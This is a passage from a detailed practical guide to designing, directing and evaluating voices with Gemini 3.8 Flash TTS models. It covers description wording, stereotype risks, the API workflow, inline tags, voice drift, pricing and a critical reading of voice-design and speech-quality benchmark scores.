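| Accent | "Scottish" | "Glaswegian" | The city, so an Edinburgh accent would be wrong |
| Apparent age | "old" | "in her early seventies" | The decade |
| Pitch | "deep" | "low for a woman" | The group of speakers to compare her with |
| Texture | "rough" | "slightly hoarse, with a dry rasp" | The kind of roughness and how much of it |
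| Habitual pace | "relaxed" | "speaks slowly, with an even rhythm" | The speed, since a relaxed person can also talk fast |
| Temperament | "nice" | "patient and dryly humorous" | The speaker's usual mood |

A role like "museum guide" can suggest several traits at once, such as clarity and friendliness, but it doesn't set them reliably. It also implies a situation, which affects how people speak. For example, a guide talks more quietly to six visitors than to sixty.

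A city or county specifies an accent better than a country does, because "British" covers Glasgow, Cardiff and Liverpool. Naming the city doesn't guarantee the right accent, but it gives the user a specific accent to check the voice against. Constantin reports that voice design works in more than 100 languages and dialects, so the description may also need to state the language. "An Italian woman" could mean someone speaking Italian or speaking English with an Italian accent.

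Giving an exact age in the description probably doesn't help. Few listeners could tell a 67-year-old from a 70-year-old by voice, and the captions in the training data may be even less precise about age. The Vox-Profile classifiers, for example, distinguish only three age groups.

Pitch words are as ambiguous in a description as in the library's pitch filter, so "low for a woman" is better than "low". A figure in hertz is less likely to help, because people rarely describe voices in hertz and the training captions probably don't either.

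Texture has the largest vocabulary. A breathy voice lets air escape audibly, a hoarse one sounds strained, as if from shouting, and a creaky one has a low crackle, often at the ends of sentences. Google's presets include "Breathy", "Gravelly" and "Smooth" voices, and every voice in the Extended Voice Library comes with a written description, according to Google Cloud's *Generate speech with Gemini TTS*. A user could borrow wording from the descriptions of voices close to the one they want. This is a reasonable starting point, though Google hasn't said that it trained Gemini on the same terms.

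Pace and temperament vary from line to line, so only a character's usual pace and temperament belong in the description. If a man loses his temper once, in chapter six, and the user designs his voice as furious, the model will have a recording of an angry man to imitate even in calm scenes. It is safer to design the voice in his ordinary mood and direct the anger in the lines that need it.

ElevenLabs also lists audio quality among the traits that users can describe in its voice design tool. If a user asks Gemini for a voice "on a crackling old radio", though, the crackle may become part of the saved voice. Adding the effect later in an audio editor lets the user limit it to scenes where the character is on the radio.

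### How much detail to give

Resemble AI, which sells a competing voice design tool, includes a basic and a detailed description of a similar voice in *How to Prompt*. The basic one asks for a woman with an Australian accent. The detailed one adds that she is middle-aged, confident and warm, speaks at a moderate pace and sounds like a knowledgeable tour guide. The detailed version gives a user a much better idea of what to expect, but it doesn't mention pitch or texture, so the voice could still be high and clear or low and husky.

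ElevenLabs tells users that more detailed prompts typically give more accurate results, but it doesn't publish figures to support this. The advice is probably right up to a point, but rare combinations of traits tend to come out worse, and long descriptions can contain contradictions. A prompt for a "frail, booming" voice will produce either a compromise between the two traits or a voice that lacks one of them.

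A useful rule is to include a detail only if a listener could hear it. A listener can't hear that a speaker has two grandchildren or a degree in chemistry. Such details may help a writer imagine the character, but they could change the generated voice in ways the writer didn't intend.

### What the model fills in

A user who asks only for "a ship's engineer" will still get a voice with a particular age, pitch and accent. The model sets these unspecified traits partly at random, so one description can yield many voices. Traits that often go with the words "ship's engineer" in the training data should also turn up often in the results.

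An English description that doesn't mention an accent will probably produce an American one more often than any other, because so much recorded English is American. Words such as "butler" or "lorry driver" might make a British accent more likely.

Naming an occupation can introduce stereotypes in the same way. Suppose half of all speakers in the training data are men, but 90% of those described as ship's engineers are men. A model that reproduced these proportions would give 90% of ship's engineers male voices.

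Guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the description, could push the share higher still. In an idealised version, each sex's share of the voices is proportional to:

(share among ship's engineers)ʷ ÷ (share among all speakers)ʷ⁻¹

When the guidance strength *w* is 2, the formula gives 0.9² ÷ 0.5 = 1.62 for men and 0.1² ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 for women. Men would then make up 1.62 ÷ 1.64, or about 99%, of the voices. If a game studio designed 20 ship's engineers this way, the chance of getting no women would be about 78%, compared with 12% without guidance. The percentages for the training data are invented, and Google hasn't disclosed whether Gemini uses guidance, but the calculation shows that guidance can make a model more stereotyped than its data.

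The language models that write training captions or expand a user's request may add stereotypes. For example, a model that tends to associate nurses with young women may add "young" and "female" to a request that contained neither word. Personality words carry similar risks, since "authoritative" could produce the low-pitched voice of an older man and "bubbly" the voice of a young woman, although people of any age or sex can be either.

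It's hard to tell from the published scores how much Gemini does this. Google DeepMind reports voice design results for English overall, other languages, accents and voice qualities, but none of these measures what the model fills in when a prompt describes the speaker as a nurse.

Users can check whether occupation affects the perceived gender of a voice by changing only the occupation in the description. They might create 20 voices from "a nurse in their forties with a Leeds accent" and 20 from "a surgeon in their forties with a Leeds accent", then ask people who haven't seen the descriptions whether each speaker sounds male or female. With only 20 of each, a small difference would mean little, because counts of 8 and 12 female-sounding voices could easily occur by chance even if both descriptions produced them half the time.

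The simplest remedy is to state the gender, age and accent whenever they matter. For a large cast, it helps to decide these traits for each character before writing any descriptions, so that the model's defaults don't determine them for roles such as engineer or nurse.

### A worked description

Suppose a producer wants a retired ship's engineer from Glasgow to narrate a podcast about the history of steamships. The example is invented, so it has no results from real recordings. The producer's first draft is short:

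> An old Scottish ship's engineer with a great voice, telling stories from history.

A very wide range of voices would probably fit this description to a listener. "Old" could mean 60 or 90, and "Scottish" could mean Glasgow, Aberdeen or Stornoway. "Great" doesn't describe anything audible. The producer has in mind a man with a low, worn voice, but hasn't mentioned his sex, pitch or texture. "Telling stories" could also produce a theatrical performance that would become tiring over a 40-minute episode about boilers.

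The producer tries again, with much more detail:

> The speaker is a man of about 70 from Glasgow, with a very strong Glaswegian accent that anyone in the world can follow. His voice is low and slightly hoarse. He speaks slowly and pauses before important dates. He is patient and dryly humorous, not theatrical. He spent forty years shouting over engines, has two grandchildren and now presents a history podcast.

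This settles the traits that were missing, but it introduces new problems:

- A very strong accent and one that anyone can follow are competing demands. The producer has to decide which matters more.
- The pauses before dates concern particular lines, so they belong in the script.
- "Not theatrical" still puts the word "theatrical" in front of the model. Text encoders often handle negation poorly, so it is safer to name the quality that the producer does want, such as "understated".
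- "Shouting over engines" explains why he is hoarse, but it could also produce a man who shouts.
- The grandchildren are inaudible.

The third version is shorter:

> The speaker is a man of about 70 with a natural Glaswegian accent and clear diction. His voice is low and slightly hoarse, and he speaks slowly and evenly. He is patient, understated and dryly humorous. He is a retired ship's engineer who presents a history podcast.

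Each sentence except perhaps the last now describes something the producer can listen for. The role may still help by suggesting someone who talks comfortably about machinery. If the voices come out too gruff, the producer can remove "ship's engineer" and see whether they improve, since the rest of the description covers what matters.

Glasgow has several accents, and a man from prosperous Kelvinside may sound quite unlike a shipyard worker from Govan. The producer could specify "working-class Glaswegian", but might do better to listen to a few voices first to see whether that detail is needed.

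### Creating the voice

Users who don't write software can enter the description in Google AI Studio and generate the voice there. For developers, the process has four steps:

1. Send the description to the part of the API that manages voices, with the voice type set to "prompted".
2. Receive a voice ID and a sample recording, which is a WAV file.
3. Listen to the sample and decide whether to keep the voice.
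4. Store the voice ID with the description, and use the ID in later requests for speech.

A developer who loses the ID can recover it by listing the project's voices. Google returns saved voices before the library voices, with the newest first.

The procedure differs slightly on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud's service for companies. The two TTS models arrived there in preview on 28 September 2026, with voice design included, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. On this platform, the developer sets the type to "VOICE_TYPE_PROMPTED" and must also set the "store" option to true so that Google saves the voice. For a cloned voice, a developer can instead receive a temporary key that expires after seven days, but Google Cloud doesn't offer this option for designed voices.

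Google Cloud also says it saves the written description and the audio generated from it, which the model then uses as the reference for the voice. This confirms that Gemini's designed voices depend on reference audio, but not that the sample itself is the reference. It is still worth listening to the sample for more than the voice's character, because a background hum or an odd, breathless mood might also appear in later speech.

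Google Cloud says that the features in its guide, which include generating speech from the ID of a designed voice, apply to both Gemini 3.8 models. This makes it more likely that Flash-Lite TTS can at least speak in a designed voice that already exists.

### Auditioning and choosing

The podcast producer might now send the finished description four times and compare the samples, immediately discarding any voice with the wrong accent or apparent age.

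The remaining candidates should read the same short passage from the podcast, with the style field empty. A sample may show that a voice is pleasant without showing how it copes with dates, Scottish place names or a joke. This passage has all three:

> In August 1812 a small paddle steamer called the Comet began carrying passengers on the Clyde. Would you have trusted the boiler? I'm an engineer, and I'm not sure I would.

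ElevenLabs requires between 100 and 1,000 characters for its voice previews, a sensible range here too. The passage about the Comet is near the short end. A producer who suspects a voice's accent is slipping could use a longer passage.

The producer should choose mainly on the lasting traits. A candidate with a convincing Glaswegian accent who speaks a little too fast is better than a well-paced one with an Edinburgh accent. The producer can ask for slower speech in the style field, but can't safely use it to change the accent. Timbre also matters, because regular listeners will hear this voice for hours, and a rasp that sounds characterful for ten seconds may grate by the third episode.

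If none of the candidates is right, the producer can revise the description or try again with the same one. A single new sample is weak evidence that a revision worked. Suppose half of the voices from a description sound too young. If the producer changes "about 70" to "in his late seventies" and the next voice sounds old enough, the new wording may have had no effect, because the old wording would have given the same result half the time. Three voices in a row that sound old enough would be better evidence, because the old wording would produce that result only one time in eight (0.5³).

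It is better to change one part of the description at a time. A producer who changes the age, texture and role together may get a better voice, but won't know which change to repeat for the next character.

### How long Google keeps a designed voice

A project can hold up to 200 voices, including both designed and cloned ones. Google saves each designed voice when the developer creates it, so rejected attempts also count toward the limit. A studio that makes five attempts at each character and deletes none will reach the limit after 40 characters. Google Cloud also limits how many voices a project can create per minute, so a program that generates dozens of candidates may get an error and have to wait.

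The one-year storage period starts when the user creates the voice and restarts whenever they generate speech with it. Generating one short line a year is enough to keep a voice, and a publisher could have a program do this for every character it might need again. Playing the old sample probably doesn't restart the period, since Google Cloud mentions only requests for new speech.

Users can also delete a voice themselves. This also removes the stored description and reference audio, so it's worth checking the voice's ID first. Deleting a Google Cloud project does the same to every voice in it.

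The stored files also let Google rebuild each saved voice when it updates the underlying model, and a voice without them stops working. Google Cloud says it uses the files only for this, encrypts them and keeps them separate from other customers' projects. That may reassure a studio whose descriptions reveal the characters in an unreleased game.

A rebuilt voice should sound like the same person if Google uses the reference audio, but it may not if Google uses only the description. Google Cloud doesn't explain how closely a rebuilt voice matches the original. Producers of a podcast that runs for years should therefore keep a few recordings of its narrator reading a standard passage, and compare them with new speech after each update.

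### Voice remixing

Suppose the podcast producer finds a narrator with the right accent and rasp, but his voice is slightly too high. Generating another voice from the original description might fix the pitch but lose the accent. With remixing, the producer could ask for a lower pitch and keep the rest of the existing voice. The change would also last, unlike an instruction in the style field.

Remixing wasn't ready for the September release, but it seems to have become available to developers by late November 2026. By October, Google was telling developers that using a voice as the base for remixing would restart that voice's one-year storage period, which suggests that the feature already existed or was close to release. But Google Cloud's October guide doesn't list remixing as a way to create a voice, and the feature wasn't in the platform's release notes as of 21 October.

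The best evidence comes from an article published on 24 November by the news site Android Authority. *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* (Keverenge and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google offers remixing to developers and links to a Google Cloud documentation page about it. That page is part of the enterprise platform's documentation, so developers using the ordinary Gemini API or AI Studio may need to check whether remixing is available there.

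Google's phrase "base voice" suggests that remixing creates a second voice and leaves the original unchanged. If so, the remixed voice would presumably count toward the project's 200 voices. The producer could then compare the two narrators and go back to the original if the lower pitch didn't work.

Remixing could also help create voices for characters from the same family. A studio might design a voice for a woman from Glasgow, then remix it to make an older sister with the same accent and a similar timbre. Voices made from separate descriptions would be less likely to sound related, because the model would generate each one independently.

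### The "Create a voice" feature in the Gemini app

Google also appears to be preparing voice design for the Gemini assistant on phones. Keverenge and AssembleDebug found text for a "Create a voice" button in version 17.78.13 of the Google app, in the menu for choosing Gemini's voice. A box below the button would let users describe how the assistant should sound. A "Surprise me" option would apparently suggest a voice for users who don't want to write a description.

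The feature had not launched when the article appeared on 24 November. Keverenge and AssembleDebug couldn't switch it on, and they warn that Google may never release it. In July, Android Authority found four sliders for the assistant's speed, energy, warmth and formality, which never reached users.

It isn't clear whether the app would use Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS or another model, or whether users could save more than one voice. Google might also restrict some accents by region. Even if the feature arrives, a voice created for the assistant may not work in an audiobook or a game, since those need a voice ID that the TTS models accept.

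## Directing how the saved voice speaks

After saving the retired engineer's voice, the podcast producer uses the voice ID to select the speaker and the style field to set the delivery of a whole turn (one stretch of speech by one speaker). Inline tags, written in angle brackets within the script, mark where to add a sound or a pause. The model reads the rest of the script word for word.

Word-for-word reading can surprise people used to older models. When Scenario put "(whispering nervously)" and "speak slowly and calmly" in its test scripts, the model read both directions aloud. It silently ignored Gemini 3.1's square-bracket tags, such as "[scared]". Scenario's own service has no style field and offers only preset voices, so its tests cover text and tags but not style directions or designed voices.

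### A three-line script

Suppose the engineer is telling the story of a boiler that nearly burst. The script is invented, and all three lines use his voice ID:

| Line | Style field | Text | What listeners should hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | The gauge looked fine at noon. `<short pause>` By one o'clock it was in the red. | His usual calm voice, with a pause before the bad news |
| 2 | shouting in alarm | Get AWAY from that boiler! | The same man shouting, with the stress on "away" |
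| 3 | quiet and relieved | `<sigh>` Nobody was hurt. The tea was still hot. | A sigh, then the same man speaking softly |

The first line has no style direction because it doesn't need one. Google says most requests need no style instruction, and advises developers to try each script with an empty style field first.

The second and third lines are separate turns so that the mood changes at a specific word. One turn can also contain a change of mood, since Google accepts a style such as "muttering, then reassuring", but that style doesn't specify where the change happens. Google's examples for a single speaker have one turn per request, so the safest way to generate this script is to send three requests and join the recordings.

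### Pace, pauses and emphasis

Commas, dashes and ellipses create small hesitations. The user adds a short or long pause tag for a definite silence. Scenario measured two long pauses at about 2.1 and 2.5 seconds, versus roughly half a second between ordinary sentences. A style such as "speaking slowly" changes the pace of the whole turn, although the engineer may not need it because his voice was designed to be slow.

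None of these methods sets an exact duration. Scenario reports that the models don't recognise SSML, an older markup language that lets developers specify pauses in milliseconds. A producer who needs exactly four seconds of silence can add it in an audio editor.

Capital letters put stress on a word, and which word is stressed can change the meaning. "The LAST train leaves at nine" emphasizes that there won't be another, while "The last train leaves at NINE" is how a speaker would correct someone who thought it left at ten. Capitals are riskier for short words that are also abbreviations, because the model might interpret "WHO" in "WHO told you?" as the World Health Organization.

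The model can also say the right word but mispronounce it. A transcription program transcribed the invented name "Brannock" in one of Scenario's recordings as "Brennok". Scenario suggests spelling difficult names as they sound, so the engineer's script might need "Mullguy" for Milngavie, a town near Glasgow.

### Laughs, sighs and listeners' reactions

Google recommends about three dozen inline tags. Two add pauses, and the rest call for something a person can do with their voice or breath, such as laugh, sigh, cough, gasp or yawn. Google advises against tags for applause, thuds and other sound effects, which a producer can add later.

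Using only the tags on Google's list is safest. In Scenario's tests, an unsupported sniff tag made the model read later tags aloud, and removing it solved the problem. Scenario got clean results by placing tags between sentences. Flash-Lite TTS handles the same tags, but Scenario says its laughs and sighs are a little less pronounced.

A tag can also affect the words around it. Scenario generated a wedding toast with tags for sobbing and crying, and the speaker sounded tearful in the nearby words. This suits a toast, but a producer who wants a single chuckle in a serious passage should check how the next sentence sounds.

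Google lists whispering both as a tag and as an example for the style field. The style field is better for a line whispered from beginning to end, because Google doesn't specify how many words a whispering tag covers.

For casual speech, Google also suggests writing hesitations such as "oh uh yeah" into the script. This could help a chatty podcast or a game character, but an audiobook narrator has to keep to the author's words.

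A listener's reaction goes between pipe characters, inside the turn of the person speaking. In "The boiler was forty years old `|oh no|` and nobody had checked it", one person tells the story and the other murmurs "oh no" without taking over. A script can use several of these marks to have two people count down together or talk over each other for a whole sentence. Google says this overlap works best with Flash TTS.

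Of these controls, only reactions written between pipes need two speakers. A request with two speakers accepts only ready-made voices, so the engineer can pause, shout and sigh in his designed voice, but the producer has to add a listener's murmurs separately.

### Voice drift

In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*, on Google's forum, a developer described voice drift in the previous model. With the same voice and settings, one recording could sound exactly right and the next could sound like another person, with a different timbre, pitch and apparent age. A later attempt might sound closer to the original. The developer didn't mind the expression varying but wanted the speaker to stay the same. The requests went through an intermediary service, so Google's model may not have been the only cause.

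To prevent drift in the 3.8 models, Google mainly advises users to write less in the style field. Someone used to the older models might write this for the engineer:

> Hamish is a 70-year-old retired ship's engineer from Glasgow with a low, hoarse voice. He is patient and has a dry sense of humor. He is tired in this scene. Do not change his voice or accent.

Under Google's advice, only "tired" should stay in the style field. The character sketch and the instruction to keep his voice steady both make drift more likely, and his name, like his age and accent, doesn't belong in that field.

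If a character needs the same mood throughout a conversation, Google recommends repeating one short style, such as "casual, friendly", word for word. Google gives no figures for how much drift a longer or reworded style causes, but a short style takes less work than a long one, so users lose little by following the advice.

This table covers drift and some other common problems. The remedies come mainly from Google's guide and Scenario's tests:

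| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker sounds like someone else in some lines | A long character description in the style field | Delete it and rely on the voice ID |
| Drift gets worse after an instruction to keep the voice steady | The instruction itself | Delete it |
| The age or accent is wrong in every line, even with no style | The saved voice | Choose or design another voice |
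| The voice becomes less steady during a long speech | Too much text in one turn | Split it into shorter turns |
| The mood changes at the wrong word | One style covering two moods | Start a new turn where the mood changes |
| The speaker reads out a stage direction | The direction is in the text | Move it to the style field |
| A square-bracket tag has no effect | The tag is in Gemini 3.1's format | Use the style field or a supported tag in angle brackets |
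| The speaker reads out several tags | An unsupported tag earlier in the script | Remove it |
| The speaker says "short pause" | An occasional fault, even with a correct tag | Use a long pause tag or punctuation |

### A dialogue between designed voices

Suppose the engineer has to argue with the Cornish ferry captain about whose ship was faster. Because both are designed voices, the producer has to build the scene one turn at a time:

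1. Divide the script into turns, and note the voice ID and any style for each.
2. Send each turn as a separate request, with the output format set to raw audio ("audio/l16").
3. Trim any unwanted silence from the recordings and join them in order, leaving a gap between turns.
4. Save the result as a single WAV file.

Raw audio is a series of samples, so a program can join two turns by appending one to the other. At 24,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, a 0.3-second gap is 14,400 bytes of zeros. If the program leaves a WAV file's 44-byte header in the middle of the scene, the header plays as 22 extra samples, which could cause a click lasting about a thousandth of a second. People who use an audio editor can avoid this by importing ordinary WAV files, because the editor handles the headers.

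The scene loses some natural timing this way. In conversation, people often reply within about a fifth of a second and sometimes start before the other person has finished. The producer has to recreate this timing by hand, perhaps by leaving a very short gap before an angry reply and a longer one before an awkward admission.

The models also can't adjust one speaker's delivery to another's tone. They accept only text, so the producer can't give them the audio of the captain's taunt before they generate the engineer's reply. A style such as "cutting in, annoyed" can help, but the producer has to listen to the captain's line first and decide how the engineer would react.

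One way to get more natural timing is to generate the scene first with two preset voices, then copy its gaps and overlaps into the version with the designed voices. The pace of the two versions won't match exactly, so the timing will still need some adjusting by ear.

Generating the scene one turn at a time makes corrections easier. If the captain mispronounces the name of his ship, the producer can regenerate that line and leave the rest of the scene alone.

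### How long a single recording can be

Keverenge reports that the models can keep voices consistent "across hours of audio", and Constantin also mentions long-form audio lasting hours. A single request can't produce that much. Google DeepMind limits the output to about 64,000 tokens, and Google counts 25 tokens for each second of audio:

64,000 ÷ 25 = 2,560 seconds, or 42 minutes 40 seconds

The true limit may be slightly higher, because "64K" in computing often means 65,536. That would allow 43 minutes 41 seconds.

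A fault in an older model supports the higher figure. In *Silence in audio files generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview TTS*, user2794 reported that short scripts sometimes produced a few words and then silence, in files about 10 minutes 55 seconds long, and attributed that length to a limit of 16,000 tokens. At 25 tokens a second, exactly 16,000 tokens would last 10 minutes 40 seconds, but 16,384 tokens (16 × 1,024) would last 10 minutes 55 seconds.

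The script has its own limit of about 8,000 tokens, or very roughly 6,000 words of English. At 150 words a minute, a typical pace for narration, that would last about 40 minutes. A faster speaker would therefore finish the longest allowed script before reaching the output limit, while a slow one like the engineer might reach the output limit first.

The claim about hours of audio can therefore only apply to a series of requests. A 90,000-word novel would last about ten hours and need at least 15 requests. For the narrator to sound the same throughout, the model has to reproduce the saved voice closely in every request and keep it steady within each one. Neither Keverenge nor Constantin describes a test of this.

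Shorter requests are usually more practical. If something goes wrong in the 38th minute of a chapter, the publisher would rather regenerate a three-minute scene than the whole chapter. Breaks between scenes are good places to join recordings because listeners expect a pause there.

Each join is worth checking by ear for a change in the voice or the room tone, the faint background sound of a recording. Google says Flash TTS should keep both steady.

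A program that generates a whole book should also check the length of every audio file. A 500-character script should take well under a minute to read, so a much longer file probably contains a fault like the one user2794 found in Gemini 2.5. In that case, resending the request produced normal audio.

### Price and speed

Willison's 78-second conversation between pelicans cost 2.74 cents, or roughly $1.26 per hour of audio. Flash TTS generated it in about 20 seconds, so an hour of audio would take about 15 minutes at the same speed.

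The cost is lower at Google's current price for Flash TTS, which is $9 per million audio tokens until 31 December 2026. An hour of audio is 90,000 tokens (25 per second × 3,600 seconds), which costs $0.81, plus less than a cent for the script.

At that rate, Willison's clip should have cost about 1.8 cents. The price will double on 1 January 2027, which would raise the clip's cost to about 3.5 cents. Neither rate matches the 2.74 cents, and Willison doesn't explain the figure. The list price is the better guide for a budget, especially since Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* gives the same rates and date for the increase.

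These are the list prices for an hour of audio, leaving out the small charge for text:

| Model and service | Until 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash TTS, standard | $0.81 | $1.62 |
| Flash TTS, batch | $0.41 | $0.81 |
| Flash-Lite TTS, standard | $0.54 | $1.08 |
| Flash-Lite TTS, batch | $0.27 | $0.54 |

Batch requests cost half as much and suit work that can wait, such as producing an audiobook. Even after the increase, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS will be 10% cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which costs $1.80 an hour.

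Flash-Lite costs a third less than Flash TTS, but the saving on one book is small. At 2026 prices, a ten-hour novel costs $8.10 with Flash TTS and $5.40 with Flash-Lite. Three complete takes with Flash TTS would cost $24.30 but take 30 hours to listen to. A company that generates 10,000 hours of customer calls a month would save $2,700 a month with Flash-Lite, or $5,400 a month from January. A company using a designed voice should first check that Flash-Lite accepts it.

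Google also has a free tier for both models, with lower usage limits. It uses content from the free tier to improve its products, but not content from paid requests, so a studio with an unreleased script may prefer to pay.

In a telephone conversation, the delay before the first word matters more than the time to generate the whole reply. Google can stream the audio as the model produces it, so the caller hears the beginning before the rest is ready. Google describes Flash-Lite as the low-latency model but gives no figure to compare with Willison's 20 seconds.

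## Testing whether the voice matches its description

A designed voice can sound excellent without matching its description. If the podcast producer asks for the voice of a 70-year-old from Glasgow and gets a flawless voice of a 40-year-old from Edinburgh, it could still get full marks on a test of speech quality. Most of the scores Google has published for Gemini 3.8 measure speech quality. Only one set measures voice design, and it comes from a company with close ties to Google.

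### Hume AI's Voice Design Benchmark

Hume AI builds speech models and also tests other companies' models. Google DeepMind publishes Hume's voice design results for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and two competitors:

| System | Overall, English | Accents | Single voice qualities | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 71.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 | 3.82 |
| ElevenLabs Voice Design v3 | 70.8 | 45.4 | 76.6 | 3.65 |
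| Inworld Voice Design | 69.8 | 35.8 | 76.3 | 3.57 |

The multilingual scores look like averages on a five-point scale and the others like scores out of 100, though Google doesn't label them.

Gemini leads ElevenLabs by only 0.6 points overall and Inworld by 1.6, but on accents it leads them by 15.4 and 25 points. On single voice qualities, presumably requests such as "breathy" or "gravelly", Gemini comes last, 2 points behind ElevenLabs. These scores are a good reason to try Gemini first for a Glaswegian narrator, but not for a hoarse narrator with no particular accent.

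Such a large lead on accents makes surprisingly little difference to the overall score. If the overall score were a weighted average of the scores for accents and single qualities, accents would need a weight of 23% to produce Gemini's overall score, 19% for ElevenLabs' and 16% for Inworld's. No single weight fits all three, so the overall score probably includes something else, perhaps descriptions that combine several traits. Most users write such descriptions, but Google doesn't give a separate score for them.

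Google also doesn't say how many descriptions Hume used, who judged the voices or how much the scores could vary by chance. The judges may not have been people, since Hume AI's benchmark site, *Real World VoiceEQ*, lists acoustic measurements and automated graders as well as human raters among its methods.

An older Hume test shows how such a comparison can work. In 2025 Hume compared its Octave model with ElevenLabs Voice Design, using 120 descriptions and three samples from each system per description. Plushcap, a site that indexes technology companies' posts, reports that 180 people took part without knowing which system had made which voice, and that they preferred Octave for audio quality, naturalness and match to the description. Hume was testing its own product, though, and the newer benchmark may use a different method.

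The number of descriptions matters because every system does better on some than on others. Suppose scores typically vary by 20 points from one description to the next, and the benchmark has 120 descriptions. The standard error of the gap between two systems, meaning the typical size of a chance difference, would be:

20 × √(2 ÷ 120) ≈ 2.6 points

A 0.6-point lead and Gemini's 2-point deficit on single qualities would then both mean almost nothing. The lead on accents would still be meaningful even if only 30 of the descriptions tested accents, because it is three times the standard error of 5.2 points. The 20-point figure is invented, and using the same descriptions for every system can shrink the error, but only a very large test would make a 0.6-point lead convincing.

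Google's table also omits at least one strong competitor. According to Plushcap, Hume published a Voice Controllability leaderboard on 17 September, six days before the Gemini launch, and announced that Fish Audio's voice design model had won nearly every head-to-head comparison. Google may be citing a different benchmark. If it is the same one, Gemini may have since overtaken Fish, or Fish may have a lower average despite winning most direct comparisons. The safest reading of Google's result is therefore that Gemini ranks first among the three systems in the table.

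### Google's ties to Hume AI

Alan Cowen, who wrote Google's launch announcement with Leland Rechis, founded Hume AI. He moved to Google DeepMind in January 2026 under a licensing deal between the two companies, and Andrew Ettinger now runs Hume.

Google is probably also a customer of Hume, which sells private evaluations and offers AI labs training data for voice design. Hume's *Our Science* describes custom tests of multi-speaker dialogue that Hume developed for "a major frontier lab" to help it decide what to improve in its next model. The page doesn't name the lab, but Plushcap's *Hume Blog* lists a case study from 29 September 2026 titled "Evaluating Google's multi-speaker TTS".

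None of this is evidence that Hume adjusted the scores, and some of its results suggest that it wasn't trying to please Google. Gemini came last on single voice qualities. The previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, is ninth on Hume's speech quality leaderboard, even though it came first by a wide margin in a June 2026 test by VoiceArena, which collects blind votes on pairs of recordings.

Google's team may also have known unusually well what scores highly on Hume's tests. Any benchmark reflects its makers' choice of descriptions, accents and voice qualities. If a model's developers would make similar choices, or train it on data from the same company, it may do better on that benchmark than on descriptions written by other people. Its score would still be genuine, but its lead might be smaller on those other descriptions.

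In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at Hume silenced names and numbers in well-known speech recognition test recordings to see whether models would still transcribe them. Some did, which suggests that they had memorised parts of the test. This is not evidence that Google did anything similar with voice design, but it shows why an independent test with new descriptions would be more useful than a more precise score.

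### Scores for speech quality

Google's other scores concern how well the models speak, usually in a voice that already exists. The main one is the overall score on Hume's TTS leaderboard, which Google calls the Overall Quality Index. These are the results, with the best competitor in Google's table:

| Measure | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
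| Overall | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.783 | 0.840 (Cartesia Sonic 3.6) |
| Human-like variation | 4.58 | 4.51 | 3.95 | 5.00 (ElevenLabs v3) |
| Multiple speakers | 4.14 | 4.10 | 3.60 | 3.85 (ElevenLabs v3) |
| Following a single style tag | 4.34 | 4.32 | 4.31 | 4.15 (Inworld TTS-2) |

The new models improved a lot at dialogue but barely improved at following a single style tag. ElevenLabs is ahead on human-like variation, where a low score means that the delivery changes less, or more wildly, from turn to turn than a person's would.

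Hume calculates the overall score from expressivity and reliability, using a method called TOPSIS. It places each system on a square with one quality along each side, then measures the distance to the best corner, *d*(best), and to the worst, *d*(worst):

score = *d*(worst) ÷ [*d*(best) + *d*(worst)]

Suppose reliability and expressivity each run from 0 to 1. A system that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.80 overall. One that scores 0.9 for reliability and 0.7 for expressivity has the same average but gets 0.78, so the formula slightly favours balance. It also penalises systems that can't take directions, because Hume AI has them read the same scripts without the directions. Neither score measures whether a new voice matches its description.

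Google's comparison is also already out of date. It includes ElevenLabs v3, at 0.706, but not v4 Turbo or v4, which joined Hume's leaderboard in October. They scored 0.91 and 0.90, almost level with Gemini's 0.92 and 0.91. The table also omits Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has 0.88. Because 2.5 Pro scores much higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash, comparing Gemini 3.8 only with 3.1 makes Google's progress look larger.

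#### Voice Arena

Google's blind tests in seven languages come from Voice Arena. The scores look like Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of votes for the model with the higher score depends only on the gap between the two scores, *d*:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In English, Flash-Lite is rated 1087 and Flash TTS is rated 1061. With that 26-point gap, listeners would be expected to choose Flash-Lite, the cheaper model, about 54% of the time. Reliably distinguishing that preference from an even split would take roughly 700 votes between the two.

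The same formula shows how Flash TTS compares with the strongest competitor in each language, if Google's scores do follow the Elo scale:

| Language | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | Best competitor | Expected share for Flash TTS against the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1061 | 1087 | 1068 (Cartesia) | 49% |
| Hindi | 1106 | 1076 | 1104 (Cartesia) | 50% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1104 | 1134 | 1080 (Cartesia) | 53% |
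| Mexican Spanish | 1152 | 1146 | 1089 (Cartesia) | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 1135 | 1156 | 1043 (ElevenLabs) | 63% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 1204 | 1181 | 1020 (ElevenLabs) | 74% |
| Japanese | 1232 | 1152 | 1048 (ElevenLabs) | 74% |

Flash TTS is clearly ahead in Japanese and Arabic, but Cartesia has no score in those languages or in Vietnamese. In English and Hindi, where Cartesia has scores, the result is nearly a tie.

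Leaving out ties can also make a lead look larger. VoiceArena's *TTS Benchmark · June 2026* (2026), apparently from the same arena, covers 44,387 blind evaluations and reports a win rate of 86.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, against 71.1% for ElevenLabs v3. These rates exclude ties, which made up 38% of Gemini's results. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the rates to 73% and 62%, and reduce Gemini's lead from 16 points to about 10.

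#### Artificial Analysis and VOICE-H

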